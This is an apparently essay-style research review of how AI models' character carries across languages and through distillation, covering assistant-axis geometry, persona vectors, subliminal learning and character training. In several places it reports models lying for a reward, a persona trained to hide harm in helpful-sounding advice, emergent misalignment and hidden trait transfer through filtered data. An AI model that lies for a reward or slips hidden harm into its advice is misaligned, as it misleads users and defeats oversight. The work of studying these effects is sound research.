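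The measurement doesn't show that Qwen is less of an assistant in Swahili, because a language can shift all of a model's states along the English direction, regardless of the model's character in that language. In the invented example, the average warm and cool English states lie at 8.6 and 3.6 along the English direction. The warm Hindi state lies at 5.0, which would be rather cool for English, but the cool Hindi state lies at 3.8, so 5.0 is warm for Hindi.

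Yoo and colleagues also compared the default states without subtracting the role-playing ones, and these states too became more similar to the English one as web share rose. This check has the same problem, because a model's average state in Swahili contains information about the Swahili language as well as the assistant, and we can't separate the two without the subtraction.

### The Chinese exception

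Chinese doesn't fit the trend. It has one of the largest shares of web text, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any well-resourced language. Its average similarity to the other 29 languages was 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 with one another. Yet the Chinese axis was the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. A language's assistant can therefore differ greatly from the English one and still be clearly defined.

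Qwen comes from a Chinese company, so Chinese probably makes up a far larger share of its training data than of the web. Yoo and colleagues also note that Qwen models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They suggest that following rules may be a larger part of the assistant's character in Chinese, citing "adherence" as one of the words associated with the Chinese axis. The word list is weak evidence, because its top word, "erotik", has no apparent connection to following rules.

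The older study by Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2, whose training data was about 90 per cent English, had relatively separate value directions for English, while those for its other languages resembled one another more. Part of the explanation may simply be that a model forms more independent representations for a language that dominates its training. This can't be the whole explanation, because English is presumably plentiful in Qwen's data too, and Qwen's English axis closely resembles its Spanish one.

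### How far the findings extend

Yoo and colleagues repeated the main measurements on two other models. The table shows how strongly each one correlated with web share.

| Measurement | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the English axis | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| Length of the axis | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
| Position of the default state on the English axis | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

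The trend is weaker in Llama but runs in the same direction, so it is probably not specific to Qwen. However, all three models were given machine-translated prompts that no native speakers had checked. If the translations into Swahili or Burmese were worse than those into Spanish, that could explain part of the trend in every model. The model judges may also have been less reliable in Swahili and Burmese.

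The correlations also don't show that a shortage of text causes the differences. Web share is only a proxy for the contents of Qwen's training data, which the researchers couldn't examine. Languages with little web text may also have received less post-training, or texts in those languages may describe helpers and AI systems differently. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models on different mixtures of languages and compare the resulting axes.

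### Moving a trait between languages

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, found that a trait learned in English has a predictable effect in Korean, which would not be expected if each language had its own unrelated character. Unlike persona vectors, their vectors are changes to a model's weights, not its activations. To make them, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues that showed a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones.

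Next, Sun and colleagues added these vectors to versions of Llama that other developers had adapted for Korean and Chinese. They interviewed the models using a personality questionnaire, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The vector for high extraversion raised the Korean model's extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. They report that the vectors for the other traits also shifted scores in the intended direction. They conclude that the vectors encode personality traits rather than vocabulary specific to English.

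That is plausible, since English phrases alone could hardly make a Korean interview sound more outgoing. But the low-extraversion vector lowered the scores by less than 0.2 points each, to 3.00 and 2.13, whereas training for low extraversion in English had lowered the score by 0.85 points. The Korean and Chinese models also came from the same Llama model as the vectors, so they shared most of their weights. The experiment therefore shows that whatever the English vector acts on survived further training in Korean, but not that models trained separately in the two languages would develop the same trait.

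Activation directions can also transfer between languages. Yoo and colleagues cite research showing that directions for refusing harmful requests are roughly parallel across 14 languages. They also cite *Cross-lingual Transfer of Evil Vectors Is Directionally Asymmetric*, in which Juann Kim and Minku Kang (2026) report that persona vectors for evil transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Llama 2 and Qwen when they used one language's value directions to classify texts in another. Transfer was more balanced in BLOOMZ, which has a more even mixture of languages.

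The angle between two directions can't explain such an imbalance, because it is the same whether measured from English to Swahili or from Swahili to English. The imbalance may arise because researchers get a cleaner direction from a language the model knows well, or because the model's behaviour is easier to change in some languages than in others.

### How a direction can differ and still transfer

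The two-number example shows how all these results can be true together. Suppose we steer the model's Hindi replies with the English warmth direction, (4, 3). Warmth in Hindi depends only on the second number, which rises by 3. That is more than the 2 units that separate cool Hindi replies from warm ones, so the English direction works well even though its similarity to the Hindi direction is only 0.6.

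The first number, which has nothing to do with warmth in Hindi, also rises by 4. This might make the replies more formal or have no visible effect. Either way, the transfer would look like a complete success on a test that scored only warmth.

Directions in two languages can therefore differ in angle, length and the model's starting state, and still affect the same trait. This makes 31 unrelated assistants very unlikely. Even the Swahili axis, at 0.378, is much closer to the English one than a random direction would be. But the repeat extractions are also hard to reconcile with a single assistant that has the same internal form in every language. The evidence fits a partly shared character with language-specific additions or distortions. The strongest evidence for a separate assistant is in Chinese, whose axis is both long and unusual. The axes for low-resource languages are shorter, so they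 could reflect either weaker versions of the shared character or different characters.

### What geometry can't show

We can't tell from these measurements whether the model would tell a Swahili-speaking baker about the risky lease. Its advice could be nearly identical despite a similarity of 0.378 if later layers compensate for the difference, or if the difference is irrelevant to business plans. The verdict could still change at a similarity of 0.95 if the model is almost as likely to give a different one.

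Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis in nine languages. Harmful replies were about two percentage points more common on average when they steered along the language's own axis than along the English one. The language of the axis therefore affects behaviour, but much less than the angles might suggest.

Close alignment doesn't guarantee a large effect either. *PRISM* (2026) steered models that can use software tools, and found that directions from any one of five languages generally worked in the other four. Of the three models, Ministral had the most closely aligned directions, with an average similarity of 0.90, but the smallest effects. Steering it in a new language changed the target behaviour by about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 64 for Qwen, partly because the researchers could steer Ministral only gently. When the direction came from another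 language, Qwen kept all of the increase in the behaviour, while Llama kept about half.

Anthropic measured the differences in warmth between languages in Claude, so the axes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama can't explain them. Even within a single model, some parts of a character can carry over between languages better than others. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes a model trained to be brief and to ask probing, Socratic questions. Across seven languages, the brevity carried over well, but the questioning depended much more on the language. This counts against the prediction that a trait persists more the more it consists of content, since probing questions are content and brevity mostly isn't. It may be easier to write less in an unfamiliar language than to ask a good question in it.

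## Does training on a model's text pass on its character?

Developers often train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. This practice, called distillation, offers another way to test whether a trait lies in meaning or wording. Suppose a teacher that habitually warns people about risks answers thousands of questions, and a student trained on those answers becomes more cautious. We can then train a fresh copy of the student on paraphrases or translations of the same answers. If only the original text makes the student more cautious, it learned the caution from the wording. If the paraphrases also make it more cautious, the caution probably came from the content or manner of the answers, which a good paraphrase keeps.

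The paraphraser is usually a language model with traits of its own, so the experimenters should run answers from a second teacher, one without the trait, through the same paraphraser and compare the students trained on each set. They should also test the students on situations unlike the training questions, so that imitation alone can't explain a warning.

### Inherited habits

Sun and colleagues, who identified chatbots from their rewritten replies, also trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then trained copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on replies from either Llama or Gemma. A classifier told these copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

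The students clearly picked up habits from the text, but the results don't show that they inherited character. The classifier could have relied on opening phrases, length and list formats, and nobody measured whether the students had become kinder or more cautious. Sun and colleagues also trained the students only on the original replies, not on paraphrases.

Some of these habits are less obvious than a stock phrase. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their teachers' typical sequences of parts of speech, even after researchers remove leftover formatting labels.

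A student model can even pick up its teacher's language. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 nano solve school maths problems in French, then trained a small Qwen model on the solutions. The student began answering English questions in French without being asked to. On average over the training run, 74.6 per cent of its answers were in French, up from 5.5 per cent before training. A penalty that kept the student close to its original behaviour early in training prevented this. The student still made most of the improvement in maths, with its accuracy rising from 29 to 52 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without the penalty.

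### Models that call themselves Claude

Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, have sometimes told users that they are Claude. Anthropic reports that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, distilled millions of exchanges from Claude. A July 2026 experiment tested whether such models behave like Claude or only use its name.

The researchers added one line to the prompt, telling the model it was Claude, and compared its behaviour with and without the line. If a model had learned Claude as a separate character, the line should make it act more like that character. Besides Kimi and GLM, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself and three open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured which identity each model claimed, whether it answered questions that are politically sensitive in China, and whether it lied in five scenarios that openly rewarded lying. In one scenario, a hiring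 manager would hire only candidates who said they had finished summarising a document.

The table shows how often GLM and Kimi lied and how often their replies contained certain phrases and punctuation. The last column shows the real Claude's behaviour for comparison.

| Measure (% of replies) | GLM | GLM, told it is Claude | Kimi | Kimi, told it is Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
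| Lied for a reward | 63–69 | 22 | 1 | 1 | near 0 |
| Phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | 12 | 42 | 11 | 11 | 88 |
| "Genuinely" | 28 | 69 | 56 | 48 | 92 |
| "I appreciate" | 11 | 61 | 21 | 23 | 1 |
| Long dashes | 54 | 93 | 95 | 92 | 0 |

GLM became much more honest under Claude's name, but the name itself was not responsible, because GLM lied 20 to 40 per cent of the time under any assistant identity, including ChatGPT, its own name and a plain "helpful assistant". Even a prompt containing only the date lowered the rate to 43 per cent. Similarly, GLM gave uncensored answers on sensitive topics 17 per cent of the time by default and 85 per cent as Claude, but other prompts that placed its developer in the West raised the figure to between 62 and 81 per cent.

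GLM took its phrasing more specifically from Claude, but exaggerated even that. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61 per cent of replies, whereas Claude hardly ever did. The researchers describe this as a stereotype of how Claude talks.

Kimi's behaviour barely changed with the name. It was about as honest as Claude, but so was GPT-5.2. Kimi's scores were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's on seven of eight personality measures, but GLM's matched almost as well. The researchers suggest that any Claude text in Kimi's training had blended into its one default assistant. But the results would look much the same if Kimi had inherited little from Claude and had received similar training in honesty.

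The researchers chose the phrases by hand, and the lying scenarios were single exchanges with fictional stakes. Claims of identity were unstable, with Kimi calling itself Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July but in none of 40 three days later, perhaps because Moonshot had changed something. Models can also learn about Claude from ordinary web pages, so the researchers don't treat the results as proof of distillation. To show what a student model inherits, experimenters need to choose its training text themselves.

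### Paraphrasing a teacher's answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, did this with teachers they had given different characters. They trained two copies of Qwen3 32B on 22 short scenarios. When a change carried a 2 per cent chance of injury, for example, one copy learned to hold the change and the other to proceed. Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, so the two sets did not differ in accuracy.

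The researchers trained three smaller models on these answers and tested them on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The Qwen2.5 7B student avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of the scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 31.0 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one. The students therefore picked up their teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm, although none of the science answers mentioned it.

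Next, Tang and Yen had the original versions of the three small models each paraphrase the teachers' answers, then trained new students on the paraphrases. The table gives the percentage-point gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students for two of the paraphrasers.

| Student | Original answers | Paraphrased by Ministral 8B | Paraphrased by Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
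| Ministral 8B | 15.2 | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more cautious student, though the gap between the two teachers' students usually shrank, sometimes by a lot. The paraphraser also affected the students. After training on Ministral's paraphrases, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm less often than before training, whichever teacher had written the answers. Comparing students of two teachers is therefore necessary to separate the teacher's effect from the paraphraser's.

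By the test's logic, the content or manner of the answers carried some of the caution, but these paraphrases may have stayed too close to the originals to show that. Tang and Yen found the places in the answers where the two teachers would have chosen different next words after the same preceding text. These made up about 2 per cent of the text. When they excluded these places from training, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of places at random did not have this effect.

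Over 90 per cent of the words from those places still appeared somewhere in Qwen2.5's paraphrases. Many were words like "the", which almost any paraphrase would keep, but about two thirds still marked a point where the teachers would have differed.

The harm-accepting teacher's more distinctive words included "spread" and "round", and the harm-avoiding teacher's included "hold", "outcome" and "alone". All five also appear in the sentences that had given the teachers their characters, such as one about rounding a risk down. The science answers may therefore have contained traces of that vocabulary, which could be part of what passed on. A close paraphrase would often keep these words.

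The effect also varied with the models. With teachers made from Mistral Small, the gap was 13.6 points for the Qwen2.5 student but only 0.3 for the Granite student. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests did not consistently follow either teacher's character. They inherited a tendency in one kind of decision rather than a whole character.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

A trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for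 its favourite animal, it may now say "cat".

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that, in the original study, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often after training with a teacher model that favoured owls. Cloud's team also used numbers to pass on broadly harmful behaviour. The effect was reliable only when the teacher and student had started as the same model.

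Later work found that traits also pass through other kinds of text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed from teacher to student in all eight new tasks tested. But the trait a student picks up isn't always the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of a teacher with a favourite colour could shift towards a related colour, sometimes more strongly than towards the teacher's favourite.

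### Does paraphrasing stop subliminal learning?

Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it write multiple paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify things. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and another copy on paraphrases from a model with no assigned preference.

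The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the first student chose the animal. In a second experiment, the teacher had to paraphrase sentences insulting its favourite animal, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Insults to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
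| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The student model's liking for dolphins rose about as much when the text insulted dolphins as when it described microscopes. A second model checked the paraphrases and found softened or reversed insults in fewer than 0.5 per cent of them, so these are unlikely to explain the increase.

This experiment shows that a model's choice among equivalent wordings can pass on a preference. It doesn't show that paraphrasing fails to remove one, because the teacher with the preference did the paraphrasing, and the original sentences had no preference to remove. Testing whether paraphrasing removes a preference would require a neutral model to rewrite the teacher's text.

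Two other studies paraphrased only the instructions and left the teacher's answers unchanged, so they don't show what happens when the answers change. Gisler and colleagues cite work by Simon Schrodi's team in which paraphrasing the instructions reduced the transfer. When Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the instructions around maths problems, students still acquired the animal preference in many of the tests.

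### Why the student must resemble the teacher

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect using directions in the model's activations. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, which makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. A filter can remove every mention of cats and still leave those changes in the numbers. When a copy of the same model is trained to produce the numbers, its activations shift in a similar direction, so it also expresses a fondness for cats.

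Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. For giraffes, rabbits, raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to a model did not produce the preference, and students did not learn it from numbers either.

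Another model's internal space is arranged differently, so the same small changes in the numbers don't point towards cats. This would explain why the teacher and student usually have to start from the same model.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA that takes less compute, but not when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. A developer's full training run might therefore not pass on preferences this way. Tang and Yen also trained their students with LoRA, so their result may have the same limit.

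Some preferences do pass between unrelated models, apparently by a different route. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied answers from biased teachers after a filter had removed every explicit reference to the bias. They averaged the embeddings of all the answers, subtracted the average for an unbiased model, and looked for the words closest to the result. For a GPT-4.1 teacher biased towards the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "fella" and "bloke". The answers leaned British as a whole, even if no single answer sounded British. Researchers can detect this faint trace of meaning without training a student.

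### Neither meaning nor wording

The number lists are harder to classify because the preference for owls is in neither their content nor their wording, in the ordinary sense of either term. Someone who reads "412, 533, 654" learns nothing about owls and has no reason to act differently. If a phrase sounds warm, other people can notice the warmth and other writers can copy it, but whether the numbers pass on the preference depends on which model trains on them. An unrelated model trained on the same numbers, in the same order, usually acquires no liking for owls.

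A teacher model can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students learned only from their own outputs and a model judge's scores, yet in some cases they acquired the judge's preference. The researchers detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were based on a different model. Tang and Yen also had their Qwen3 teachers score students' own answers. After this training, Granite avoided harm in 42.5 per cent of scenarios when the harm-avoiding teacher had scored its answers, and in 33.4 per cent when the harm-accepting teacher had.

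This complicates the test at the start of the section. If the teacher and student share a starting model, a trait that survives paraphrase may have passed from one to the other through small preferences among synonyms. The student should therefore come from an unrelated model, as Ministral and Granite did in Tang and Yen's main experiment. The paraphrase should also change much more of the text.

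Translation would do that, but none of these experiments trained students on translations of a teacher's answers. Researchers could have an unrelated model translate the two Qwen3 teachers' science answers into Korean, train Granite on each set, and test its decisions in English. If Granite learned the science equally well from both sets and the gap disappeared, the English vocabulary probably caused it. If the gap remained, the English words could not explain it, but word choice still might, because a consistent translator could have replaced "hold" with the same Korean word each time. Splitting the answers among several translators would make that less likely.

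## What does persistence across languages show about the depth of character training?

We can test a trait's depth if we define it as how well the trait survives changes of context that its training did not cover. Suppose developers train a model, entirely in English, to point out risks. The trait is fairly deep if the model still warns a bakery owner about a risky lease both after the owner tells it to drop the act and when the owner writes in Hindi, and shallow if either change removes the warning.

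Depth in this sense depends on what the training covered. A Hindi warning is good evidence of depth if the model was trained only on English examples, but poor evidence if it was trained on thousands of Hindi ones. A trait can also persist through one kind of change but not another.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this definition well. Developers train Claude to write the Assistant's side of a conversation, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side instead. In their example, the user is about to flip a coin and will give the Assistant a harmless dice problem if it lands heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variations, Claude generally gave a much higher probability to the outcome the Assistant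 would prefer, while the base model stayed near 50 per cent.

The preference therefore came from post-training and persisted in a setting unlike those Claude was trained on. A one-word answer also has no tone, so a habit of sounding kind can't explain the result. But the test was in English, like nearly all tests of how deep character training goes.

### Open Character Training, step by step

Companies reveal few details of how they train character, but Maiya and colleagues published a full method. They used it to train three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas. These included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a loving one, one that put human flourishing first, and a "misaligned" one that hid harm in helpful-sounding advice.

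For each persona, the researchers first wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. For example, the humorous assistant's constitution includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid of gentle teasing.

The next stage was preference training. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without it. Training then made the small model more likely to produce the teacher's answers and less likely to produce its own. Because the small model didn't have the constitution to follow, it had to learn the persona as its ordinary way of answering.

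In the last stage, the model wrote its own training text. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests to reflect on itself, such as by writing a long Wikipedia-style biography. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 conversations with itself, using the same persona on both sides. Training on these 12,000 texts was meant to teach details of the character that ten statements leave out.

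Maiya and colleagues chose this stage partly because of the work on subliminal learning. The model may therefore learn some things from small preferences among words in its own reflections rather than from what the reflections state.

### How well the personas held up

In the first test of depth, the models answered 500 English prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions to stop acting, such as a request to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from. When the persona came only from a prompt, the models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering their activations worked much better for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. Character training was the most reliable method on average, and the reflective stage improved it further.

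In a second test, the original model, before any character training, wrote the first reply. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model continued the conversation. An ordinary first reply might draw the trained model back into ordinary behaviour. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores (maximum 1).

| Model | Preference training only | With the reflective stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
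| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

By our definition, these personas are deeper than prompted ones, at least for these two changes of context. But the classifier may be detecting wording. Both its training data and the replies it classified were in English, so it could recognise the poetic assistant by its metaphors and the sarcastic one by a few stock openings. The second-turn scores might have risen because those phrases became more frequent, with no change in what the models advised. Paraphrasing the replies before classifying them would have helped to separate the effect of wording from that of content.

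The researchers also measured which traits a model prefers to show. They told it to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer a user's message without naming its choice. A judge decided which trait the reply displayed. They used 25,000 such replies to rank about 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

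The training overrode many of the differences between the starting models. This is expected because all three had the same teacher and constitution, and it doesn't show how well the preferences would persist in a new context. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have been detecting its own version of a supportive reply. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate models can be circular.

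Their tests of general ability hint that a persona can change more than wording. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed answers, so the model wrote no reply that could sound sarcastic or kind. Llama's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent with the misaligned persona, but only to 65.3 per cent with the loving one. The misaligned constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, so the researchers suggest that the drop may be part of the character. However, many of the teacher's misaligned answers contained subtle errors, so Llama could have learned to answer wrongly without acquiring a malicious character. Qwen's score on the same exam hardly changed.

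### Was the trait there before the training?

A cautious character trained in English might persist in Hindi because the base model was already cautious in both languages. Base models are recognisable even in translation, so they have something characteristic before assistant training.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when traits first appear inside a model. They extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they rewrote their prompts as descriptions of a character called Alex, such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet full of cash.

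Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, yet could steer the finished chat model. The main findings also held for Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

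The researchers then compared the stages of post-training. Training on example answers weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect, while preference training produced most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

More cautiously, I would say a vector shows that a model can express a trait when pushed, not that it does so by default, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being violent. Pretraining may supply the ability to write both a cautious adviser and a reckless one, while character training determines which of them answers the bakery owner.

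Evidence from a different kind of training fits this picture. Training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this effect in Qwen2.5 14B to a small set of activation directions that existed before the harmful training. Removing those directions from the model's activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. However, the original model had already been post-trained, so the directions may have come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

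To judge how deep character training goes, we need to compare the trained model with its base model in every language. If both give the same warning in Hindi equally often, the caution may be very robust, but character training didn't produce it.

### What the persona selection model predicts

The persona selection model gives reasons to expect that English training will affect other languages and that this effect will be limited. In Marks and colleagues' formal version, pretraining leaves the language model with a range of possible characters for the Assistant, some more probable than others. Each training example then raises the probability of the characters who would have written it.

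A model can learn a behaviour from training that contains no examples of it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

A made-up example shows how the limit arises. Suppose there are three possible Assistants, and a character who is cautious in English writes a cautious English reply 90 per cent of the time, while one who isn't does so 10 per cent of the time. For each cautious English reply in the training data, we multiply the first two probabilities below by 0.9 and the last by 0.1, then rescale all three to total 100 per cent.

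| Possible Assistant | Before training (%) | After one example (%) | After three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious in English and Hindi | 30 | 64 | 75 |
| Cautious in English only | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| Cautious in neither | 60 | 14 | Under 1 |

The probability that the Assistant is cautious in Hindi rises from 30 to 75 per cent without any training in Hindi. A million more English examples would leave it at 75 per cent, because the two characters who are cautious in English predict those examples equally well. Pretraining sets this limit, which would be lower if the pretraining data had mostly described advisers who are frank in English and deferential in Hindi. A few Hindi examples could then raise the probability above the limit, which no number of English examples could do.

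On this account, if a character trained in English persists in Hindi, training selected a character that the base model already treated as the same in both languages. A character that changes also fits the theory, because Marks and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, so the theory is hard to test by persistence alone. They also think the evidence doesn't quite support treating training as only this kind of updating, so the limit may be less strict in a real model.

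### Training in many languages, or translating from English

A trait could also persist across languages because developers trained it in each one, which is a serious possibility for commercial models. When Claude advises a Hindi speaker and a French speaker to call a domestic violence hotline, outsiders can't tell whether the behavior carried over from training in one language or was trained separately in each.

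Alternatively, the model may in effect compose an English reply and translate it. Claude tends to reason in English before answering in another language, which would have this result. The same thing could happen without visible reasoning in English. Yoo and colleagues cite research finding that the intermediate states of English-centred models often line up with English when the models process other languages.

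A model that plans its responses in English and then translates them would carry everything over, including stock phrases like "Great question!" Persistence would then be evidence that the model translates well. Switching to Hindi would hardly count as a new context, because the planning would still happen in English. Qwen's Assistant Axes differ across 31 languages, so that model probably doesn't always translate from English, but it could some of the time.

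### What English-only training does in other languages

No published experiment appears to have trained a full character in one language and then compared the model's choices in other languages with those of an untrained control. Several studies have done parts of this.

The clearest example of transfer concerns toxic language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes models trained only on English preferences and tested in 17 languages. For one multilingual model, mGPT, the probability of producing toxic text fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The model can't have learned to avoid Korean insults by memorising English ones, but avoiding insults is much narrower than having a character.

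This kind of transfer is not unique to character. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports that, after training on English data only, models that improved more on an English knowledge test also tended to improve more on the Japanese and Chinese versions. If facts and exam skills transfer across languages this easily, a trait that also transfers may be no deeper than those facts and skills.

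Changes made directly inside a model can also carry over to other languages. Xu and colleagues found that directions for Chinese social values, taken from Chinese text, also increased support for those values in five other languages. Sun and colleagues trained personality vectors on English dialogues, and these vectors raised extraversion in Korean and Chinese. The team measured this with questionnaire interviews, so we don't know whether the models made different choices.

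The closest study to the missing experiment tests whether training in English can remove a value in other languages. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy further on general helpfulness and another on programming, both in English. They then asked 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages, including Arabic, Hebrew, Thai and Vietnamese, and used a model to score the answers for compassion.

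| Model | English questions (%) | Other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the English training | 60.2 | 38.6 |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| After programming training | 65.2 | 48.6 |

After helpfulness training on English data, the model kept about 59 per cent of its original score both in English and in the other languages. The training therefore weakened the value by about the same proportion even in languages where the model had no new examples to copy.

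The scores depended on content as well as tone. One question came from an Australian farmer whose land was overrun by wild horses. The model with helpfulness training explained culling, fencing and permits, and scored zero. The model with programming training also said culling might be the most effective option, but it discussed the ethical difficulties and described fertility control and rehoming as alternatives.

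However, part of the drop may have occurred because the model's answers became worse in general, since the helpfulness training also lowered its score on control questions from 56 to 22 per cent. Seawell and colleagues conclude that the compassion training had gone deep. To show this, they would also need scores in each language for the original Llama, before the compassion training. Without them, we can't tell how much compassion the training added outside English.

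They contrast compassion with more general moral reasoning, which they think is tied to English. On 67 English questions about moral uncertainty, the programming-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points. When they reran the test with Malay and Hindi versions included, the two models scored almost the same overall. But the gap on the English questions was only 2.8 points in that second run, so the change of language doesn't explain most of the drop. This is therefore weak evidence that moral reasoning fails to transfer.

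### When a trait only seems lost

The Hindi part of that test shows the opposite mistake, where a trait seems lost because the model is weaker in the language. When asked a question in Hindi, the programming-trained model answered in Hindi 60 per cent of the time, and the helpfulness-trained one only 23 per cent. Both models' Hindi answers scored much lower than their English ones, so the programming-trained model lost points for doing what a Hindi speaker would want. Someone who saw only the totals might think its moral reasoning was shallow.

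In an extreme case reported in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered 52.4 per cent of English exam questions correctly when its role was described in English, but 24.9 per cent when the role was described in Khmer. The lower score is about what guessing among four options would produce. The paper warns against blaming the persona, since the model may barely have understood the Khmer instructions.

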